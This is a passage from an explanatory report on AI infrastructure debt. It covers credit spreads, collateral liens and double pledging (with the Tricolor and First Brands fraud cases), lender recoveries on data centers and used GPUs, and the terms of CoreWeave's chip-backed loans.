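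(A high interest rate is not the same as a high spread. The Bank of England thinks AI borrowing may itself be helping to push up real interest rates around the world. If the government's rate rises from 4% to 5% and a developer's from 7% to 7.5%, the developer pays more, but its lenders earn less for taking the risk.)

### Private loans to AI firms

Bond prices do not cover private loans. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues found in BIS Bulletin 120 that private loans to AI firms carried an average spread of 6.2 percentage points. They expected private credit to play a rapidly growing role.

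In June 2026, the BIS found that private loans to AI and information technology companies tend to be larger than loans to other sectors, while their length and pricing are "broadly similar". The BIS thought this raised questions about lending standards. A lender would normally want a higher rate for lending more to one borrower, unless that borrower was safer.

Lenders may earn less for the risk on AI loans than on other loans, even at a similar spread. For example, if 4% of ordinary borrowers default each year and lenders recover 60% of what they are owed, the average loss is 1.6 percentage points, which leaves 4.6 points of a 6.2-point spread. If AI borrowers default as often but their lenders recover only 30%, because the collateral is aging chips, the average loss is 2.8 points, which leaves 3.4. Those lenders would still make money on average, but their spread after losses would be about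 a quarter smaller.

The same spread could also be generous. If the AI borrowers had long contracts with Microsoft or Alphabet and only 1% defaulted each year, lenders who recovered 30% of the defaulted debt would keep 5.5 points of the spread after losses. The BIS average includes software companies as well as data centers, so it cannot show which case is more common.

### Complacency or sound borrowers?

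Spreads have moved little while borrowing has soared, which suggests that lenders may be complacent. If private lenders price AI loans like other loans, and corporate bond spreads in general are already unusually low, AI borrowers get cheap credit without showing that they are safer than anyone else. The BIS also found that investors' enthusiasm had let more funds enter this lending. Competition between funds can push spreads down even if no lender thinks the borrower has become safer.

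The Fed surveyed 23 contacts at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms in September and October, and 87% of them named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May. But Yicai reports that many were thinking of high share prices or AI-driven cyberattacks as well as complex financing, so those who named AI may still expect Alphabet to repay its bonds.

Spreads may instead be low because most of the money has gone to companies that can repay it. According to Yicai's summary, investment-grade technology companies issued most of the debt the Fed counted. Weaker AI borrowers also pay wider spreads, which supports this explanation, since investors who had stopped assessing risk would charge everyone about the same.

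The chip vehicle that leases to Anthropic gives a more direct test, because it sold debt with and without a guarantee at the same time. Lenders accepted 5.75% with Broadcom's guarantee but wanted 8.5% without it, so the unguaranteed lenders plainly saw some risk that Anthropic would not pay its rent. If they would lose everything in a default, the extra 2.75 percentage points cover a 2.75% chance of default a year, or about 13% over five years. If they would recover half, the extra interest covers a chance of about 25% over five years.

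That suggests these lenders were attentive, but it does not prove they charged enough. A lender who expects Anthropic to keep growing at its recent pace might find 8.5% very attractive, while one who expects cheaper models to take its customers might not lend at any interest rate.

High share prices protect lenders less than they appear to. Aldasoro and colleagues saw a tension in the fact that share prices had "run far ahead of debt market pricing". Suppose an AI lab owes $30 billion, and has an 80% chance of being worth $20 billion and a 20% chance of being worth $500 billion. Its shares are worth about $94 billion on average, because shareholders have a 20% chance of keeping $470 billion after the debt is repaid. The lenders appear to have a cushion about three times the size of their loan, but they also have an 80% chance of losing a third of their money.

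Low spreads make sense for Microsoft and Alphabet, which can repay from their other businesses. But a spread that is normal for corporate loans could be far too low for a loan that depends on one lab's rent or on the resale price of chips, especially if the lender has misjudged what it could seize and sell.

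## Can the same asset be pledged to more than one lender?

A company in the United States can pledge the same chips to two lenders, often legally. The law mostly determines which lender collects first. When the BIS warned about assets "pledged multiple times", it did not specify whether it meant fraud or one of several ordinary arrangements in which more than one debt depends on the same asset. Lenders can lose money in any of these cases, but they cannot charge for the risk of a second loan they don't know about.

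### How a pledge works

Suppose a neocloud wants to borrow $4 billion against chips it owns. Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted with small changes, sets the rules. The neocloud signs a security agreement, which describes the chips and lets the lender seize them after a default. Once the lender advances the money, it has a lien that binds the neocloud.

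That lien gives the lender little protection against anyone else. To get more, the lender normally files a financing statement in the state where the neocloud is incorporated. This short public notice names the borrower and the lender and indicates the collateral. Lawyers call the lien "perfected" after this step. An unperfected lien ranks behind a perfected one, and a bankruptcy trustee can usually cancel it.

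If two lenders have perfected liens on the same asset, the one that filed first usually ranks first, whatever the dates of the loans. A lender may file before lending if the borrower agrees. Suppose Lender A searches the register on 1 March, finds nothing, lends $4 billion on 3 March and files on 10 March. Lender B files on 5 March but doesn't lend until 20 March. B ranks first, although A lent more than two weeks earlier. A careful lender therefore files, searches again to confirm that nobody filed earlier, and only then lends.

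Article 9 makes an exception for a lender that pays for particular equipment. That lender ranks ahead of earlier filers if it files within 20 days after the borrower receives the equipment. Many banks take a lien on everything a company owns or will ever acquire. Without the exception, such a bank would rank first on every chip the company bought later, and nobody else would want to finance those chips. But the exception also means that someone could search the register ten days after delivery and find nothing, and a lender with a better claim could still file five days later.

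The rule is stricter for inventory, which under Article 9 includes goods that a company leases to others. A vehicle that buys chips and leases them to an AI lab probably holds them as inventory. A lender that financed the purchase would then have to file before the chips arrived and notify any lenders who had already filed against the vehicle's inventory.

Buildings come under each state's property law instead. The lender takes a mortgage and records it in the county where the land is, and an earlier mortgage generally ranks ahead of a later one. Cooling and electrical equipment fixed to the building can fall under both systems. Finding every claim on a data center therefore requires searching several places, and some liens are not in any public register.

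| Asset | How a lender usually protects its lien | Does the state register show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Files in the borrower's state | Yes, under the borrower's name |
| Land and building | Records a mortgage in the county | No |
| Rent for the building | Records its claim along with the mortgage | No |
| Rent for leased chips | Files in the borrower's state, or takes possession of the lease | Not always |
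| Shares in a project vehicle | Files in the owner's state, or holds the share certificates | Not always |
| Money in a bank account | Signs an agreement with the bank that holds it | Not necessarily |

### What a search misses

State registers list filings under the borrower's name, so nobody can search by a chip's serial number to find out who has a lien on it. If two sister companies both claim to own the same chips and each pledges them, a search under either name will show only one of the filings.

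The financing statement also leaves out the size of the debt. It usually lasts five years, so it can outlive the loan, and it can also cover a loan that the lender never made. A new lender who finds an old filing has to ask the borrower or the earlier lender about it, and a borrower who needs the money has a reason to mislead the new lender.

Article 9 allows a filing to describe the collateral as "all assets". Later lenders can see from it that an earlier lender may have a claim, but not which assets that lender is relying on as collateral. The security agreement has to be more specific, but it is not public.

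A public filing can also describe collateral too narrowly, as a Texas bankruptcy court ruled on 29 May 2026. The law firm King & Spalding's *Summary Judgment in Receivables Perfection Dispute* (2026) describes the case. An investment fund called Evolution had bought unpaid invoices from subsidiaries of First Brands, a bankrupt car parts company. Its contract also gave it a lien on the invoices it had not bought, but its public filings in Ohio, Delaware and New York covered only "Purchased Receivables". The court held that a reasonably careful lender would read those words as describing a purchase, and did not have to track down the contract to check. Evolution therefore ranked behind the lenders who had financed First Brands during its bankruptcy on about $60.5 million of invoices.

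This ruling helps later lenders because it lets them rely on the wording of a filing, but it can hurt a lender whose own lawyers worded the filing too narrowly. Evolution's contract gave it a broad lien, but the narrow wording of its filing meant that it ranked behind the bankruptcy lenders.

Transfers between companies create another gap. Suppose a neocloud incorporated in Delaware sells pledged chips to a sister company in Nevada without its lender's consent. The lien normally follows the chips, and the Delaware filing remains effective for a year. During that year, a new lender who searches under the Nevada company's name won't find the lien but will still rank behind the old lender. If the old lender doesn't file in Nevada within the year, the new lender moves ahead.

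(Trucking the chips from one state to another does not have this effect, because the place to file depends on where the owner is incorporated. If the owner itself moves its incorporation to another state, its lender generally has four months to file there.)

Foreign companies are even harder to search. Some countries keep a register much like the American one. If a company's home country doesn't, Article 9 requires lenders to file in Washington, D.C. But a foreign court may apply local rules to chips located in its country, and a lien may be valid under those rules even if it never appeared in an American register. A lender to a group with vehicles in several countries therefore needs local lawyers as well as a search.

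### What "pledged multiple times" can mean

In the fraudulent version, a borrower promises two lenders the first lien on the same chips. Each lends $4 billion and expects the chips to fetch $3 billion after a default, so each expects to recover 75%. If the borrower defaults and the chips do fetch $3 billion, the first lender to file takes all of it. The second recovers nothing, even though it valued the chips correctly. It would recover 75% only if the chips fetched $7 billion, because the first lender would take $4 billion before it received anything.

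The first lender to file still loses the $3 billion if the other lender financed the purchase of the chips and met the deadline. Whichever lender wins may have to wait for a court to decide.

The break-even formula from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much this risk adds to the credit spread a lender needs. With a 2% yearly chance of default and a 75% recovery, a lender needs a spread of 0.5 percentage points to cover its average losses. If one borrower in 20 has secretly pledged the chips to someone who filed earlier, and these borrowers default no more often than the others, the lender needs slightly more, about 0.58 points.

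But companies are more likely to pledge an asset twice when they are running out of cash, so a small amount of double pledging can matter a lot. If the dishonest borrowers have a 20% chance of default each year, the lender needs almost 1.5 points, about three times as much as before.

A second lien is lawful when the borrower discloses it and the contracts allow it. The second lender knows it will be repaid after the first, so it lends less or charges more, and the two usually agree on who may seize and sell the chips. A second lien is generally still valid if the first loan's contract forbids it, but the borrower breaches that contract by granting it.

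Two loans can also depend on the value of the same chips even if the chips are pledged only once. A vehicle can pledge its chips to one lender while its parent pledges shares in the vehicle to another. The parent's lender can claim only what remains after the vehicle has paid its own debts. Hyperion may be an example, if Blue Owl's funds rather than the joint venture issued the debt.

Lenders can also borrow against the loans they make. A private credit fund that has lent $4 billion against chips might pledge that loan to a bank and borrow $3 billion through a credit line called a warehouse line. The fund then needs less of its investors' money, and the bank's security depends on chips it may never have inspected. The BIS describes banks' exposure to private credit funds as growing and opaque, though it has no separate figure for AI loans.

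The table compares these arrangements if the chips sell for $3 billion. It assumes that the second-lien loan and the loan to the parent are smaller, as would be normal.

| Arrangement | Lender with the first claim on the chips | The other lender |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent double pledge | Lent $4 billion, collects $3 billion | Lent $4 billion, collects nothing |
| Disclosed second lien | Lent $4 billion, collects $3 billion | Lent $1 billion, collects nothing |
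| Loan to the parent, against its shares | Lent $4 billion, collects $3 billion | Lent $1 billion, collects nothing from the shares |
| Bank loan to the chip lender | Lent $4 billion, collects $3 billion and passes it on | Lent $3 billion, collects $3 billion |

In the last row, the loans add up to $7 billion against $3 billion of chips, yet the bank gets all its money back and the fund's investors lose $1 billion. The total is therefore a poor guide to the losses unless you know who has a claim on what. In the first three rows, the sale proceeds all go to the same place, and the main difference is whether the second lender knew this in advance.

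A milder problem arises when several loans depend on the same customer. Suppose an AI lab agrees to pay a neocloud $1 billion a year. Each year, the neocloud owes $600 million on a chip loan, $200 million for electricity and $300 million in rent, which its landlord needs to repay a mortgage. The landlord's lender sees a contract worth more than three times the rent, and the chip lender sees one worth 1.7 times the payments it is owed. But the neocloud's bills total $1.1 billion, so it cannot pay them all even if the lab never misses a payment.

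A guarantor can overcommit in a similar way. Meta's guarantees at Hyperion and El Paso start at about $41 billion in total. That is a legitimate use of Meta's credit, and Meta could probably afford to pay both guarantees. A weaker guarantor might be able to cover either project but not both.

### Tricolor and First Brands

Two companies that went bankrupt in September 2025, neither of them an AI company, are the best recent tests of whether lenders can fail to notice that an asset has been pledged more than once. Tricolor, based in Texas, sold cars to people with poor credit and lent them the money to buy them. First Brands, based in Ohio, owned well-known makers of filters, brakes and wipers.

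The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto* (2025) alleges that by August 2025, Tricolor had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral but had only about $1.4 billion. Prosecutors attribute the $800 million gap partly to double pledging and partly to falsified data that made nearly worthless car loans look acceptable. They do not say how much of the gap came from each.

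The US securities regulator, the SEC, alleges in *Daniel Chu; Jerome Kollar; Ameryn Seibold* (2026), a summary of its August lawsuit, that Tricolor double-pledged "hundreds of millions of dollars" of car loans. It says Tricolor pledged some both to lenders and to pools that backed bonds, while telling the bonds' buyers that nobody else had a lien on the loans. Investors were still owed more than $945 million of principal on those bonds when the company failed. The government says Tricolor owed its lenders about $923 million, according to the law firm Cadwalader. The eventual losses should be smaller than these outstanding amounts because some of the car loans were real.

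Tricolor's former finance chief and another finance executive pleaded guilty to fraud in December 2025, and the former chief operating officer has since done the same, according to the National Law Review (2026). Daniel Chu, the founder, has pleaded not guilty. The court scheduled his trial for 19 October 2026, but his lawyers asked for a delay. Law360's *Ex-Tricolor CEO Says Feds Botched Warrants In Fraud Case* reports that in September he also asked the judge to exclude evidence from searches of his communications.

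Prosecutors also quote a secretly recorded call from August 2025, when lenders had begun asking questions. Chu said that if the lenders sent an auditor and asked to see records on a screen, "that would be a problem". If prosecutors have interpreted this correctly, a fairly basic check could have exposed a fraud that had allegedly been running since 2018.

First Brands was much larger. When it filed for bankruptcy, it had $12 million in its corporate bank accounts and more than $9 billion of liabilities, according to *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2026). The January indictment accuses the founder, Patrick James, and his brother Edward of pledging some collateral two or three times.

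First Brands raised cash by selling its customers' unpaid invoices to finance companies, and it allegedly invented some invoices, inflated others and pledged some twice. Car parts in its warehouses were also allegedly pledged twice. Companies that Patrick James owned borrowed money to buy parts from First Brands and pledged those parts to their own lenders. Prosecutors allege that First Brands' senior lenders already had liens on the parts, which also stayed on First Brands' balance sheet. The debts of James's companies did not appear there, so the senior lenders could not see those loans in the accounts they received.

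The James brothers have pleaded not guilty, so much of this remains an allegation. But Peter Brumbergs, a former executive, told a judge that he had double-pledged collateral, according to Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Executive Brumbergs Detailed Fraud in Guilty Plea* (2026). The company's former finance chief has also pleaded guilty to fraud and agreed to testify. In July, the new chief executive, Charles Moore, testified that he had found the same assets repeatedly securing loans from different lenders (Wells, 2026, *NEW FIRST BRANDS CEO DETAILS ALLEGED FRAUD IN BANKRUPTCY COURT*). The admission and the testimony are strong evidence that double pledging happened at First Brands, but they don't establish how much there was or what Patrick James knew.

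The amount may never be certain. The law firm Nelson Mullins' *First Brands After Conversion* (2026) lists about $6.1 billion of debt on the balance sheet, $2.3 billion borrowed through special vehicles and $2.3 billion tied to invoice sales, but warns that the categories overlap and that nobody has matched all the debts to the assets behind them. A court-appointed examiner ran out of his or her $7 million budget before finishing the work. On 1 September 2026, the judge converted the remaining cases to Chapter 7, a liquidation run by a trustee. He had made clear a week earlier that he was not deciding the fraud claims.

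### Two sets of lenders and one warehouse of parts

One First Brands dispute involves a loan of about $43.8 million from Aequum Capital to Broad Street, a vehicle that pledged car parts as collateral. Broad Street had supposedly bought the parts from First Brands Group, but they were on the books of its subsidiary Cardone. The senior lenders already had a lien on Cardone's parts.

Legge (2026) reports in *First Brands Prepetition Lenders Seek Preliminary Injunction to Freeze Aequum Sale Proceeds* that the bankrupt company has admitted the parent held no interest in the parts it claimed to sell. The senior lenders argue that Broad Street therefore never owned the parts and had nothing to pledge. Aequum replies that the parent often acted for its subsidiaries, and that the senior lenders' contracts automatically released their liens when the parts were sold.

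In June, the judge ordered that the money from selling the parts stay in escrow until he decides who ranks first. Wolfe and Legge report in *Court Grants Prepetition Lenders' Preliminary Injunction Against SPV Lender Aequum* that the parts brought in about $20 million, so Aequum will recover less than half its loan from them if it wins and nothing if it loses. Aequum denies that this was double pledging, arguing that the parts were not on the lists other lenders used to decide how much to lend. The senior lenders' lawyer accepts that Aequum itself did nothing wrong.

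The dispute could also hurt Wells Fargo, which finances Aequum through a warehouse loan. Aequum's lawyer argued that freezing the money would put that loan into default. The judge froze the money anyway, partly because Aequum was obliged to pass it on to its investors, and the senior lenders might never have recovered it from them.

Other First Brands lenders are in a similar stalemate. In *First Brands Pact Clears Way To Sell Collateral During Dispute*, Zigterman (2026) reports that lenders to several of the company's vehicles agreed in May to let collateral be sold while they and a rival financier, Onset, dispute who owns it.

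### Why the lenders did not notice

In his interim report, the First Brands examiner blamed the way finance companies in North America buy invoices, according to Global Trade Review's *Weaknesses in US factoring programmes “critical” to First Brands alleged fraud*. First Brands staff typed invoices into spreadsheets and uploaded the spreadsheets to a shared platform, and the finance companies generally bought the invoices without seeing the originals. First Brands owed them an estimated $2.3 billion when it went bankrupt.

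Customers also paid First Brands, which passed the money on to the finance companies. It could therefore repay one finance company with cash it had just raised from another. Two investors who are suing Leucadia, one of the buyers, claim that direct control of customers' payments would have made any double pledging immediately obvious. Leucadia's parent, Jefferies, denies fraud.

Lenders in Europe checked borrowers more carefully. Witnesses told the examiner that banks there often took data directly from a company's own accounting system. European teams at Citi and BBVA turned First Brands down after finding problems with the information it provided. These witnesses were First Brands executives, who may have had reasons to emphasize the lenders' carelessness. The high price of some American arrangements was also a warning. They cost First Brands 20–30% shortly before it failed, which a company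 that could borrow elsewhere would not have paid.

So professional lenders can miss double pledging for years, but mainly when they rely on the borrower's own records. A search of the public register could have shown a senior lender's filing against First Brands, but not whether a given invoice was real or whether a box of parts belonged to the parent or to Cardone.

### Could it happen with AI chips?

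The BIS named no borrower, so it is unclear whether any company has pledged AI equipment twice. A lack of known cases would be only mildly reassuring, because both of the alleged frauds began around 2018 and came to light when the companies ran out of money in 2025, while most AI debt seems to be less than a year old.

AI equipment is in some ways easier to verify as collateral than car parts or invoices. A borrower can easily fabricate an invoice but would struggle to pass off an empty data hall as a full one. A large project may have all its chips at one site, where an inspector can count the racks and record their serial numbers. Nelson Mullins recommends using unique identifiers across all of a borrower's loans as one way to catch collateral that several lenders have financed.

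Serial numbers expose double pledging only if someone compares different lenders' records, though. Every car Tricolor financed had its own identification number, and the company still allegedly pledged the same car loans to several lenders. Two lenders could likewise list the same chips in separate private contracts without either noticing. An inspection can confirm that an asset exists, but not that only one lender has a claim on it. Cardone's parts existed, for example, and two sets of lenders still claim them.

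The rent is easier to check. A data center often has a single tenant, so the lender can ask that tenant to confirm the lease and pay the rent into an account the lender controls. First Brands' finance companies would have had to ask many customers to do the same. A tenant would also have good reason to question two sets of payment instructions for the same rent.

The lenders are mostly large institutions that can afford these checks, but large lenders can still end up in disputes over collateral. Bank of America is among the senior lenders now fighting over Cardone's parts. A chip lender may assume that another lender has done the checks, and a fund competing for a deal may not want to delay it with an inventory count.

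Project vehicles can make it easier or harder to check for other claims. A new vehicle with one building, one loan and one tenant has no earlier lenders, and its contracts normally forbid further borrowing, so a search under its name should find only that loan. But that search doesn't show whether the vehicle owns the chips free of other claims.

Suppose a neocloud has a bank loan secured on all its present and future equipment. It buys $1 billion of chips and sells them to a new vehicle, which pledges them to a private credit fund. If the bank never released its lien, the bank and the fund may both have a claim on the chips, and the bank's could rank first. This can happen without any dishonesty if a lawyer forgets a form. Nelson Mullins recommends that lenders obtain every release before they pay out a loan, because a missing one "turns expected collateral into an ownership dispute".

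More transfers create more chances to make that mistake. At $500 million a batch, SpaceX's $51.3 billion chip lease would involve over 100 deliveries, but a single entity buys all the equipment, which should keep the records fairly simple. A neocloud that financed 100 batches with ten different lenders, and then swapped broken chips between sites, would find it much harder to keep every serial number on the right list.

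Deliberate double pledging therefore seems unlikely in a deal like Hyperion, where one strong tenant, a few large investors and their lawyers are watching the same campus. It is more plausible at a smaller neocloud that is short of cash, borrows from many funds and keeps the equipment records itself. An honest mistake, such as a missing release or the wrong owner, could happen in either case and would probably be discovered only when somebody tried to sell the chips.

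## What would a lender recover if the tenant stopped paying?

A lender usually sells the chips only as a last resort. The loan contract gives the lender several earlier chances to limit its losses, and a good replacement tenant may make a sale unnecessary.

The $10 billion project vehicle from earlier spent $4 billion on a site, building and power supply and $6 billion on computing equipment. Suppose its tenant's rent leaves it $1.3 billion a year after running costs, and it pays 6% interest on its $8 billion loan and repays $500 million of principal a year. After three years it owes $6.5 billion, and in the fourth year the tenant's revenue falls short.

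### From a missed payment to a seizure

The vehicle owes its lenders $890 million that year, including $390 million in interest. Its income would normally cover the full $890 million 1.46 times. Lenders call this ratio debt service coverage, and according to *Collateralized Chip Obligations (CCOs)*, a blog post on chip lending, they usually require at least 1.3 to 1.5.

If the vehicle's income drops by 40%, it receives $780 million a year, $110 million less than its debt payments. A reserve worth three months of debt payments, about $220 million, would cover that shortfall for two years. If the tenant stops paying altogether, the reserve runs out after three months, or sooner if the vehicle also has to pay for electricity and staff.

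Coverage below one breaches the loan terms well before the vehicle runs out of cash. Typically the vehicle must then stop paying its owners, and the lender can negotiate. The lender might accept smaller installments for a while, or agree to wait if the owners put in more money. Waiting is often sensible when a building secures the loan, but the chips in this project lose $1 billion of book value a year, so a lender that waits a year for a struggling tenant may lose more than it gains.

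If the talks fail, the lender can demand the whole $6.5 billion and seize the collateral. It can sell the equipment and the building separately, or take the shares in the vehicle and own a working data center. Taking the shares usually keeps the permits and the power contract in place. But if the vehicle files for bankruptcy first, American law halts the seizure until the court allows it.

A lender may find it harder to run a data center than to seize it. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion financing from June 2025 in which lenders to the AI lab xAI obtained the right to take over its Colossus cluster of 200,000 chips and rent it to other companies. McNulty puts the yearly failure rate of such chips at roughly 9%, which would mean about 49 failures a day at Colossus. Without engineers who know the cluster, a lender would soon have fewer working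 chips to rent out. The rating agency KBRA lists the ease of replacing the operator among its main credit considerations in *AI Compute Infrastructure* (2026).

### Default and lawful exit

A tenant that stops paying breaks its lease, so the vehicle, as landlord, can claim the lost rent, but the claim may be worth much less than the rent remaining on the lease. If the tenant is bankrupt, American law limits a landlord's claim for future rent on a building to one year's rent or 15% of the remaining lease (up to three years' rent), whichever is greater. With ten years left at $300 million a year, the landlord could claim about $450 million of the $3 billion, plus any rent already overdue. It would then have to share the tenant's remaining money with other creditors.

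A tenant that leaves under an exit clause owes no further rent, only what the contract requires on departure, such as a guarantee payment. The vehicle still owes its lenders $6.5 billion, but the lenders get some notice, and a solvent tenant can honor its guarantee.

A strong tenant therefore gives a lender little protection if the contract is easy to leave. Chicago Booth gives the example of a ten-year contract that the customer can cancel after 90 days. Something similar happened in November, when Anthropic returned chips it had been renting from SpaceX on 90 days' notice, according to Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*. Anthropic had plenty of cash, but SpaceX still had to find new customers for the chips, and it lowered its rents.

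### What used chips are worth

A company that writes chips off over six years still values them at half their cost after three. Resale prices suggest this is optimistic. According to Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), Nvidia A100 chips that cost $10,000–15,000 new in 2023 were selling for $2,800–4,500 in April 2026. Based on the middle of each range, the chips had kept about 29% of their price. The blog post on chip lending uses a similar curve for the newer H100, from $40,000 new to $12,000 after three years.

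This evidence is thin because Standard Mobile Company is a reseller and the H100 curve is an illustration rather than a record of sales. The market is also young. A marketplace for used H100s and A100s opened only in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). Standard Mobile Company estimates that upgrades in 2025 and 2026 put $4.2 billion of used chips on the market. If the example project's chips sold for $1.5 billion, the sale would equal more than a third of that two-year supply.

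Rents for older chips also fell steeply at first. A SemiAnalysis index cited in *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) shows that H100 rents dropped about 57% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025. A shortage of newer chips then reversed part of the fall. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the H100's hourly rent rose 22%, from $2.69 to $3.28, in the month to early September 2026, when the chip had been on the market for four years.

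Customers still rent older chips. CoreWeave has signed contracts into 2029 for A100s, a model from 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Tom's Hardware attributes this to limited power and older infrastructure. A hall built for A100s may lack the power or cooling for the latest chips, so the owner would gain little by removing the A100s.

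Rents and resale prices are hard to reconcile. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the rent in actual deals in mid-October. At that rate, an H100 rented 70% of the time would earn about $16,800 a year before the costs of electricity, space and staff. That is more than the $12,000 the chip should sell for after three years. Either the resale curve is too low for a market short of chips, or buyers of used chips expect rents to fall.

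(Advertised rents were $3.53 at the time, so a lender that valued its collateral from price lists would have overestimated its income by 29%.)

Those buyers may have been right to be cautious. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell 30–40% within a few weeks in November, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), citing The Information. One explanation is that new US export controls left more chips for American customers. Costlier financing and construction delays had also reduced demand.

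Other prices moved less or rose. Elon Musk confirmed that SpaceX had cut rents for small clusters, but said rents for large training clusters were still rising. In the last full week of November, one measure of rents for Nvidia's B200 rose 4.7% while rents for its costlier B300 fell 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). H100 rents rose that week too. The shortage has helped owners of older chips, but a lender should not count on it lasting for the rest of a five-year loan. Multi-year rents, which matter most to that lender, fell furthest.

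### Buildings, grid connections and power contracts

Feeley expects most of what a lender recovers to come from sites that already have power, and expects buyers to price the chips like leftover inventory. That is plausible because a building can house several generations of chips. But a data center has few other uses, and its next tenant may need different cooling.

A grid connection is the right to draw a certain amount of power at a particular place. Where new projects wait years for one, it can be worth more than the electrical equipment that came with it. But the lender usually cannot sell it separately from the site, and may need the utility's consent to transfer it. In a slump, other developers abandon their projects and the queue gets shorter, so the connection loses some of its value.

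A power contract can be an asset or a liability. Suppose a data center's owner has agreed to buy 200 megawatts of electricity around the clock at $60 per megawatt-hour. If the market price rises to $80, the contract saves the owner about $35 million a year. If the price falls to $45, the contract costs the owner an extra $26 million a year, and if the building is empty, the owner may have to resell the unused power. CoreWeave warns investors in a filing, excerpted in the collection *Primary documents*, that it commits to long-term power contracts before it has customers for the data centers.

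Many lenders that take chips as collateral have no claim on the building that houses them. CoreWeave rents much of its data center space, so a lender that seized its chips would have to pay the landlord or move the chips to another site with enough power.

### Why collateral loses value when borrowers fail

A chip's owner has running costs that do not fall with the rent. Suppose the rent is $3 an hour and running costs are $1, leaving a margin of $2. If the rent drops 40% to $1.80, the margin falls 60% to $0.80. A buyer who values the chip by its future margins would then pay about 60% less for it. The same drop in rent also makes a neocloud more likely to default.

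This makes average recovery rates misleading. Suppose that in four years out of five, 2% of borrowers default and lenders recover 80%. In the fifth year demand slumps, 20% default and lenders recover 40%. The average default rate is 5.6% and the average recovery across the years is 72%, so a lender that simply used the averages would expect to lose

5.6% × (1 − 72%) ≈ 1.6% a year.

But most defaults happen in the bad year, so the true average loss is

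0.8 × 2% × 20% + 0.2 × 20% × 60% ≈ 2.7% a year.

The lender would need a credit spread about 1.7 times as wide to break even.

A slump also removes buyers. The natural customers for a used cluster are other neoclouds, which would be short of money too. Chicago Booth warns that if several large AI labs failed to honor their commitments, many chips could reach the market at once. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost entirely cut off companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers, according to Feeley. (Musk runs a company that would benefit if its weaker competitors had to sell cheaply.)

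A tenant could default even while demand for AI was strong. If a lab failed because customers preferred a rival's models, the rival would need more computing power and might rent the chips the failed lab had been using at full price. Lenders would recover the most in that case, and the least if total demand for AI fell short of what the industry had planned for.

### CoreWeave's loans

CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, publishes the main terms of its chip-backed loans, which makes it the clearest example of how such loans work. It sets up a subsidiary for each large loan, and the subsidiary borrows in stages as it buys equipment. The terms below come mainly from CoreWeave's 2025 annual report (CoreWeave, 2026) and its accounts for the first quarter of 2026. SOFR is a benchmark interest rate for overnight loans.

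| Loan agreed | Maximum | Interest | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | $2.3 billion | 15% (effective rate) | Quarterly, until March 2028 |
| May 2024 | $7.6 billion | 11% (effective rate) | Quarterly from January 2026; each draw due within five years |
| July 2025 | $2.6 billion | SOFR + 4 points | Monthly, from April 2026 to August 2030 |
| September 2025 | $3.0 billion | SOFR + 4.25 points | Quarterly from July 2026; each draw due within five years |
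| March 2026 | $8.5 billion | SOFR + 2.25 points, or US Treasury rate + 2 points | Monthly after the drawing period, until March 2032 |
| May 2026 | $3.1 billion | SOFR + 4.5 points | Due in about 5.5 years |
| August 2026 | $2.6 billion | SOFR + 5.5 points | Due in September 2031 |

For the loans up to March 2026, lenders have a first lien on nearly everything the subsidiary owns and on the shares in it. They also limit each loan to a percentage of the equipment's cost. CoreWeave's debt notes do not give that percentage, so outsiders cannot tell how large the lenders' cushion is.

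Whether reselling the chips would cover the unpaid loan depends on the share of their cost that lenders financed and on the repayment schedule. Suppose lenders finance 80% of the cost of some H100s and the borrower repays an equal amount each year for five years. The table compares the remaining loan with the chips' resale value on the curve above, and with half that value.

| Years after purchase | Loan remaining, as a share of original cost | Resale value | Recovery | Recovery if resale prices halve |
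|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 70% | 100% | 55% |
| 2 | 48% | 45% | 94% | 47% |
| 3 | 32% | 30% | 94% | 47% |

The schedule protects lenders fairly well against ordinary aging, but not against a slump.

Lenders also rely on customers. The security for the March 2026 loan includes contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). That is more than twice the loan, though the contract revenue also has to pay for electricity and space. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave’s New $3.1B Loan Tests Wider Market for AI Infrastructure Debt* reports that the May loan depends on two large customers without investment-grade ratings. Its spread is twice that of the March loan.

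The August loan carries a different risk because it lasts about five years, while its customer contracts average only three. Earlier loans had contracts that lasted as long as the debt, according to *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026), written by Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that advised the company. If CoreWeave borrowed the full $2.6 billion and repaid it evenly, it would still owe about $1 billion when the average contract ended. CoreWeave presents the gap as a sign that lenders are confident in long-term demand for chips, but the lenders also wanted a percentage point more in interest than in May.

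Wing VC's *How the GPU Became Collateral* concludes from these spreads that lenders are pricing the customers' credit and the length of their contracts, not the resale value of the chips. That seems right for the Meta loan. But after the contracts behind the August loan end, its lenders depend on what the chips can still earn, so part of the extra interest must compensate them for that risk. Some of it may also reflect market conditions, since The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) reports that the spread widened while CoreWeave was arranging the loan.

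CoreWeave, the parent company, unconditionally guarantees the loans from 2023 to 2025 and also guarantees the August 2026 loan. It gives only limited guarantees for the Meta loan, so those lenders mostly cannot pursue it for a shortfall, but they have a reserve that covers three months of debt payments and running costs.

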